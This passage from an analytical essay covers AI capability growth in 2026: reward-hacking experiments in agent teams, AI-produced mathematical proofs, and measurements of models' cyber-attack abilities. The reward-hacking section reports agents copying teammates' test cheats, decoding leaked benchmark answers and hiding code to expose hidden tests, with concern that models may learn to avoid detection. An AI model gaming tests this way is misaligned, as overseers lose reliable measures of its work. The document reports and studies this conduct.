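These studies mostly tested agents alone, but developers increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments to test whether one agent's cheating spreads to others. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of these used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

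Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, from Zhong and colleagues' collection. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier work, usually labeled as accepted or rejected by the system. The system normally accepted anything that passed the visible tests, including cheats.

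| What gpt-5.6-luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of seeing an accepted cheat is far too large to be chance. The effect also appeared in other models. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, compared with 9% without one, and gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, compared with 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

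Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the cheat may show agents how to pass a test that correct code always fails. The evidence suggests that both matter. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the cheating rate from 96% to 68%, so the label made a difference. But most agents still cheated after reading that line, which fits the second explanation.

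Cheating carried over to new work to some extent. Agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time without seeing any teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and the system labelled nothing as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

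The cheats were ordinary, and most of the agents' abilities stayed the same, since the model could already write code that recognised a test. But how often they used that ability changed abruptly. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might have been astonished by how often a team of identical copies cheated. Karnofsky's scenario, in which vast numbers of AI workers turn against people, assumes that the copies would coordinate. Vaid's agents influenced one another without planning to, although copying a bad program is very different from turning against people.

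The experiments may also exaggerate how often cheating would spread in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every problem contained a test that honest code could not pass. Agents that can succeed honestly have less reason to copy a cheat.

### Whether stronger agents find stranger cheats

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more often. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their performance on visible and hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems that offer chances to cheat, showed no significant trend in cheating over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but the best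 combination of model size and scoring still left a hacking rate of 11.9%.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks. Suppose a weak model solves 20% of ordinary tasks honestly and cheats on 30% of the rest, while a strong model solves 90% honestly and cheats on 80% of the rest. The weak model cheats on 24% of all tasks and the strong one on only 8%. If the tasks can't be solved honestly, the rates become 30% and 80%, and the strong model looks much worse, as strong models generally did in Zhong and colleagues' study.

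*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, finds mixed results on how often more capable models hack, but concludes that they hack in more sophisticated ways. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking, then found the encoded answers online and tried to decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see.

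These cheats take more steps and more knowledge of how testing works than falling over to gain speed. But a security engineer could follow every step, so they are still ordinary means. So far, stronger agents have mostly combined a larger number of known techniques and have not relied on facts that people don't know.

Agents also seem to prefer easy cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a word game in which researchers hid the solution at six levels of difficulty, from an obvious file to an encrypted one deep among many folders. On average, agents cheated less at each harder level. Two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. Developers can therefore prevent a lot of cheating by closing obvious loopholes. The remaining cheats may be stranger, however, because only agents that can find difficult ones will still succeed.

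Reward hacking may also appear rather suddenly as models grow. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one training environment, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, once a model could also predict what the grader would accept. Researchers could measure that ability directly, and similar measurements might help developers notice the danger before they see any cheating. However, one environment is too little evidence to rely on.

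Most of these studies would have difficulty detecting an exotic cheat. Researchers usually count a solution as cheating when they, or another AI system, recognise what is wrong with it. If an agent fooled a test in a way that nobody understood, the solution would look like a success. *ImpossibleBench* is better because any pass is a cheat, even if nobody knows how the agent did it. But Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort the passes into four known kinds, so they could have overlooked a rare fifth kind.

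It is also unclear how well the results apply outside tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the main uncertainty as whether models would do such things under natural conditions, not whether they can. Records of misbehaviour in real use help answer this.

Cheating already makes it harder to measure how fast AI is improving. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable. It found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, and wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to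 avoid detection.

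## The AI mathematics of 2026: new ideas or known ones combined

A program can pass its tests by cheating, but a bad proof is much less likely to pass in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small piece of software, checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. People still have to confirm that the code proves the right statement, since Lean can't check whether someone has proved an easier one by mistake.

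Mathematics is the best available record of how AI systems reach difficult goals, because the goals are exact, a computer can check the results, and experts can often trace the ideas in a proof to earlier work. The main weakness of this record is that companies choose the problems and mostly publish their successes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes an unusually complete count from 2025, when four mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

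People who call an AI proof new may mean that it uses a new method, that it combines known methods in a way nobody had tried, or that no human can read it. Only a new method would be exotic in the way the air conditioner was. A proof can be too long to read and still use only known methods. Schoolchildren know how to multiply, for example, but multiplying two numbers of a million digits each by hand would fill more paper than anyone could read.

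### A counterexample from another field

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Large grids with carefully chosen spacing do slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε and arbitrarily large n.

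*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof and comments by nine mathematicians. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, which form lattices in many dimensions, and projected each lattice onto the plane. In suitable systems, many numbers have size 1 in every dimension, and each produces many pairs of points one unit apart.

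The gain was extremely small. In the simplified proof, one explicit choice of numbers gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, soon found a construction with about n^1.014 pairs (Senger 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*).

Most of the tools already existed. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build the number systems used in the proof, and others had used similar sequences of systems to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit in this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

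Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the construction because finding it required someone to doubt Erdős, spend a long time generalising his grid, and know the right part of number theory, which was an unlikely combination. Even an expert who tried this approach might have decided it could never work. Experts would therefore have doubted a short description of the plan, but the complete proof convinced those who checked it.

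Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" might be one hint here. Someone without the hints can try every possibility, and there are 2^k of them if the hints total k bits. If each takes a day to try, a 10-bit search takes one person nearly three years and a 20-bit search takes almost 2,900 years. Ten thousand AI agents working at the same speed would finish the 20-bit search in 15 weeks, but a 30-bit search would take them nearly 300 years.

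Gowers guessed that this proof needed only a short set of hints. He thought Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related Erdős problem would have needed a much longer set. If he is right, patience and wide knowledge explain much of the model's success. But he did not expect this to stay true of AI mathematics for long. He predicted that AI systems would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected.

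### Missing credit

Later in the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. According to the conjecture, any network of points joined by lines has a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice, unless removing a single line would cut one part of the network off from the rest. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces use each edge exactly twice.

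The model used 64 subagents and took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. OpenAI instructed it to assume that a proof existed and not to reply that the problem was unsolved. The instructions also kept most of the subagents from knowing which approach looked most promising, so that they would explore different ones.

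Bloom called the proof short and elementary, and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. He suspected that a human would have tried the natural version of the key step, seen it fail and given up, whereas the AI system kept trying small variations. He also complained that OpenAI's paper did not mention a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which contained the main ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, had found similar omissions in the unit distance proof.

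Anyone who judges an AI proof by the paper that comes with it is therefore likely to overestimate how new it is. People can also underestimate how new a proof is, because human mathematicians combine known ideas too, and almost any proof looks like such a combination once experts have taken it apart.

In July an Anthropic model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Like the unit distance result, the disproof was a counterexample, which can be very hard to find but does not always need new theory.

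### A new idea about the primes

A result in August is better evidence that AI systems can have new ideas. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis says that all of them, apart from some that mathematicians already understand, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%.

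Anthropic says that an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After some encouragement, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result.

Claude relied heavily on recent papers about the zeros and on a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Its boldest step was to put all the zeros into one calculation, in which those on the line contribute positively and those off it negatively. A fairly simple inequality then showed that at least 67.2% of them are on the line.

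James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide." His judgement carries weight because he knows the field. But Anthropic describes the result as a combination of earlier work. Both descriptions can be accurate, because mathematicians often use "new idea" to mean a sufficiently unexpected way of using old results.

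Whatever was new in Claude's argument, experts could understand it well enough to reuse it within weeks. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof, from September, of the two-thirds bound and an October paper that raises the figure to 67.35%.

### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof, checked in Lean, that under these equations a fluid's speed can become infinite at some point. Real water will not do this, because the equations are only a model of it.

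TechSpot reports that OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Groups of agents pursued different approaches, and OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between the groups. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, their combined running time would have been about a century.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, not OpenAI, developed the approach, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using it on a related problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted it after hearing of their progress, but OpenAI denied this. In either case, people devised the central strategy and the AI system carried it through.

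This is close to the scenario Karnofsky and Christiano describe, in which AI systems win by speed and numbers. It also shows that such a group can divide up at least one very hard problem, although humans still carried the ideas between its parts. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid starts out calm and nothing pushes it from outside.

### The Riemann hypothesis

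On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone to the full Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof used many things people had toyed with but never managed to put together. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University later condensed the proof's argument to half a page.

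On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, having found the proof with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed that it was correct and proved the right statement.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a note in which Alpöge describes how they found the proof. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His argument uses polynomials whose zeros repeat many times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each one repeats ten times, there can be at most ten different zeros. This limits how many solutions an equation can have.

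Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in chains of theta lifts. Each lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs." When X is a million, the chain has roughly 1,000 lifts.

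Alpöge chose the general approach and steered Claude towards a simpler problem he already understood. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He has not published his prompts or said how much computing power he used, so outsiders cannot tell how far Claude would have got without him. The unit distance proof is clearer evidence of what an AI system can do alone, because the model produced it in one attempt with no human help beyond the question.

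Experts do not yet agree on how new the Riemann proof is. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients" from the October result. Maynard thought it too early to say how much of it was a deep conceptual advance and how much came from existing techniques. Researchers in Zagreb who translated the proof into ordinary mathematical language found that some key steps use earlier results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić. The original code mentioned neither of them, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*.

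### How much warning there was

Weaker results preceded the Riemann proof, as people who expect gradual progress would predict. AI systems made small improvements in 2025, found counterexamples in the spring and summer of 2026, and solved a Millennium problem in September. But hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof. Maynard said in August that Claude's method for the zeros offered no way to prove the full hypothesis. He may well have been right about that method, but AI proved the hypothesis another way about three months later. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has used AI extensively, suggested in October that a proof might come in 2050.

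Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The most obvious warning, the quasi-Riemann result, came only 45 days before the full proof. Alpöge's timeline begins with another OpenAI announcement on that same day, about a determinant related to Stepanov's argument. The last stage was too short for most experts to revise their expectations, although the sequence looks gradual on a list of results.

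### Whether people can read the proof

Many reports said that the Riemann proof would fill 250,000 pages in ordinary language. Alpöge later said the figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Five days after he published the code, colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it by 99.6%.

| Proof | Lines of Lean code |
|---|---|
| Cycle double cover | 5,713 |
| Unit distance | 14,831 |
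| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | About 76,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | About 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | About 17 million |

*Beyond the Library* (2026) gives the line counts for the two shortest proofs, and another team needed about 33,000 lines for the unit distance proof. A proof's length in Lean is a poor guide to whether humans can understand it. Anthropic produced the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem from a proof that number theorists have understood since the 1990s. The counts also depend on how much background mathematics Lean's library already contains and which older results the programmers assume without proof.

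By early December, there were written versions of the Riemann proof that people could read. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had outlined the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, and two full accounts ran to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing. Siniša Slijepčević, who led the Zagreb team, estimates that a professional mathematician would need several years to check everything.

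Part of the difficulty is bad writing, and Alpöge himself said the original code was "full of garbage". But several dozen AI agents, prompted hundreds of times by mathematicians, took four days to untangle the most important construction, which the Zagreb team calls a theta tower. For a short time, people knew that the most famous conjecture in mathematics was true without knowing why. Tao complained in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that people had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it.

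The evidence from 2026 is strongest for new combinations of known ideas. Experts have found familiar ideas in nearly every proof they have had time to study, and were often surprised that nobody had combined them before. The August result and the Riemann proof are reasonable evidence that AI systems can also produce ideas experts consider new, although experts will need longer to judge the Riemann proof. None of these proofs has turned out to be permanently unreadable to humans.

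### Bostrom's machine and Yudkowsky's canary

In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, whereas the actual proof took a mathematician, an AI model and an undisclosed amount of computing power. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because his AI might keep acquiring hardware even after it found a proof. Checking the proof in Lean would reduce doubts about the answer with far fewer resources, but such an AI could still assign some probability to an error in Lean.

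The comparison is more informative about human estimates of difficulty. In March, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may contain one of these, but it took far fewer resources than Bostrom's example suggests. People who say a dangerous technology would require a vast effort could be wrong in the same way.

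Yudkowsky said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, though the same process might produce more dangerous material. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

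The main reply is that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Understanding AI suggests that AI systems could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A plausible reason is how they are trained. TechSpot notes that developers can train a model on millions of attempts when a computer can mark each one right or wrong, which is harder where correctness is less clear.

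Both views treat the availability of a test as decisive, so they are closer than they sound. They disagree about how many dangerous abilities can be tested. Breaking into a computer can be, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Much of AI research also has measurable results, and the weaknesses that AI systems have found in cryptography show that mathematical skill can matter outside mathematics. Winning a government's trust over several years has no such test. The Riemann proof should therefore make people considerably more worried about automated AI research than about political manipulation.

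### What does not carry over to physical goals

Claude could try 650 bad ideas about the zeta function and lose only some computing time, whereas a system that made that many failed attempts to take over a power station would probably alert somebody. OpenAI's 10,000 agents also didn't have to wait for chemical reactions or deliveries.

Mathematics also resembles chess in that the rules are fixed in advance. The Riemann proof, however strange its argument, follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. It is therefore good evidence that AI systems can find consequences of known rules that people have missed for 167 years, but it gives very little evidence of whether they can discover unknown rules.

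Finally, nothing like Lean exists for most physical plans. Lean could check a proof that a bridge will stand if its steel has a certain strength, but it could not check whether the steel has that strength.

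## Measurements: how cyber-attack and persuasion abilities have grown

Cyber attack is one of the easiest dangerous capabilities to measure because a computer can check whether an attacker has got into a network. The UK government has tracked this capability since 2023. Scores have risen sharply several times, but these jumps don't always mean that ability rose as sharply.

Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each step has the same chance of success, p, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then p²⁰.

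| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Attacks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 7.9 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 16.3 | 67% |

Three successive models with these success rates would improve fairly steadily at each step. But someone who counted only finished attacks would see the first model fail almost always and the third succeed two times in three.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

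*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost none of a set of arithmetic problems right until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then accuracy rose sharply.

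Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A model that answers 5,413 when the sum is 5,412 usually gets no credit, although three of the four digits are right. When the researchers gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The researchers also made image-recognition models appear to jump in ability by deliberately choosing harsh scoring methods.

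Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scores. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, this made it possible to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

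So a real jump can still be predictable if somebody runs the right test on weaker models first. The warning may be short, though. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fourfold increase takes only about seven months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

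An attacker has to find a flaw and then write a program, called an exploit, to use it. Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, much more visibly at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models reproduce known flaws from a description. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on the Firefox browser in which Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

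Nearly all of those 181 exploits used the same two flaws. When testers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

Scoring partial progress shows some of the steps that led up to this. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which gives models 41 known flaws and scores their progress on five tiers. Every model could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6, released in February, also made some progress in the middle tiers. Mythos Preview reached the top tier, full control of the program, for 21 of the flaws, and no other model reached it under the same conditions. The middle-tier results would have been a useful warning in February, but researchers did not complete ExploitBench until later, when the older tests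 had become too easy for Mythos Preview.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a test that closely resembles the 20-step example. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times in ten.

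If all 32 steps were equally hard, those averages would mean success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step. Opus 4.6 would have finished about a fifth of its attempts and Mythos Preview just under half, but both finished fewer. Some of the later steps are probably harder than the rest, though ten attempts per model are too few to be sure. A model's score can rise abruptly once it gets past one hard step, even on a test that gives partial credit.

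The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How far above the trend

AISI also measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these models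 were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Part of the difficulty was that the test had become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. When a model passes a test completely, the result shows only that its ability is above a certain level.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

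Mythos Preview's seven-month lead was a real jump on a trend that was already very steep. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, seven months of progress makes it nearly three times as long. The jumps that AI Impacts looked for in older technologies were much larger in years, putting some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, but technologies such as steamships improved slowly. Someone who had extrapolated the trend in task length would still have expected a model like Mythos Preview within about a year.

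Rivals caught up quickly on some measures. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Epoch AI thinks such results made the two models look more alike than they were, because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and scores on many of the tests were already close to the maximum. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack six times in ten, compared with three times in ten for GPT-5.5. The later version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

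AISI found that the best model anyone can download, GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026), trailed the leading cyber models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for downloadable models released between January and September 2025. This roughly matches Hanson's argument that competitors would stay close together. It also means that a company that keeps a dangerous model private may give defenders only about half a year to prepare.

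### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, and note that a model better at repairing flaws will also be better at exploiting them. Anthropic's index of general ability fits this account, since it rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where one divides the two periods. Anthropic says the faster progress came from human research, with little help from AI.

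The company may instead have trained the model directly on cyberattacks. Hacking suits this kind of training unusually well, because there is plenty of software to practise on and a computer can check whether an attack worked. The model's hacking scores also rose much more than its scores in most other subjects, as one would expect from targeted practice.

If Anthropic's account is right, a dangerous capability can appear as a by-product of other work, and a developer may discover it only by testing the finished model. If the suspicion is right and developers choose to create such capabilities, they can see them coming, but competitors could probably create them too, using existing models rather than waiting for larger ones.

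Anthropic's account deserves more weight than the suspicion, because its researchers know how they trained the model, while the suspicion is a guess based on the pattern of scores. The two may also differ less than they seem to, since a model that spends months learning to find out why programs crash is practising much of what an attacker does.

### Familiar flaws, longer chains

Mozilla had fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox that Opus 4.6 helped to find. It then fixed 271 more that it found with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Many of the 271 were probably minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official list for the Firefox release with these fixes credits Claude with only three of more than 40 vulnerabilities.

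Mozilla's engineers said that a top human researcher could have found any of the flaws. According to heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI*, they also doubted predictions that AI will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability that people can't understand. They expect the flaws to run out, because a program contains a finite number of them.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview worked by ordinary means, but it has two weaknesses. People who have just seen a flaw may overestimate their chances of having found it themselves, especially if it had been there for years. Testers also mostly find what they look for, and Carlini and colleagues concentrated on one well-known family of flaws, partly because software can confirm these automatically and partly because their team knew them well. They were therefore less likely to find a completely new kind of flaw.

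One of the old flaws had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Human experts could have done the same work, but they would have charged far more to read the same code carefully a thousand times.

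Epoch AI is less confident that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But companies were also spending much more on looking for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had.

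Several companies were more impressed by how Mythos Preview combined minor flaws into a serious attack. A burglar might similarly need an unlocked gate, a forgotten ladder and an open upstairs window, each only a small risk by itself. A program with 100 minor flaws has about 3.9 million possible groups of four. Nearly all are useless to an attacker, but someone who judges each flaw separately will miss the few useful ones.

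One of these attacks surprised Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of ExploitBench. Lee and another specialist had privately discussed the plan and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out without any published description to copy. The attack still counts as ordinary means, because the two specialists understood why it might work and doubted only that it was practical. But defenders who ignore attacks that would take a human too much work will have to reconsider many of them.

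The model also had clear limits. When outside testers put an early version in a properly configured, fully updated sandbox (an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything else), it found no new way out.

### GPT-6 Astra's rating

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the cyber abilities of a model called Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, restricting access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had first given a model the next level down, High, in February.

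OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can earn the Critical rating. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against such systems when given only a general goal. The second condition is closer to exotic means. OpenAI does not say which condition Astra met, but most of the evidence it describes concerns the first.

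OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser but were forbidden to give it any ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, working with up to 64 subagents. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

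Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks Astra may have remembered some of the answers. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory can't explain the whole improvement.

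Irregular, an outside company, also found a large improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34.

| Difficulty people predicted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

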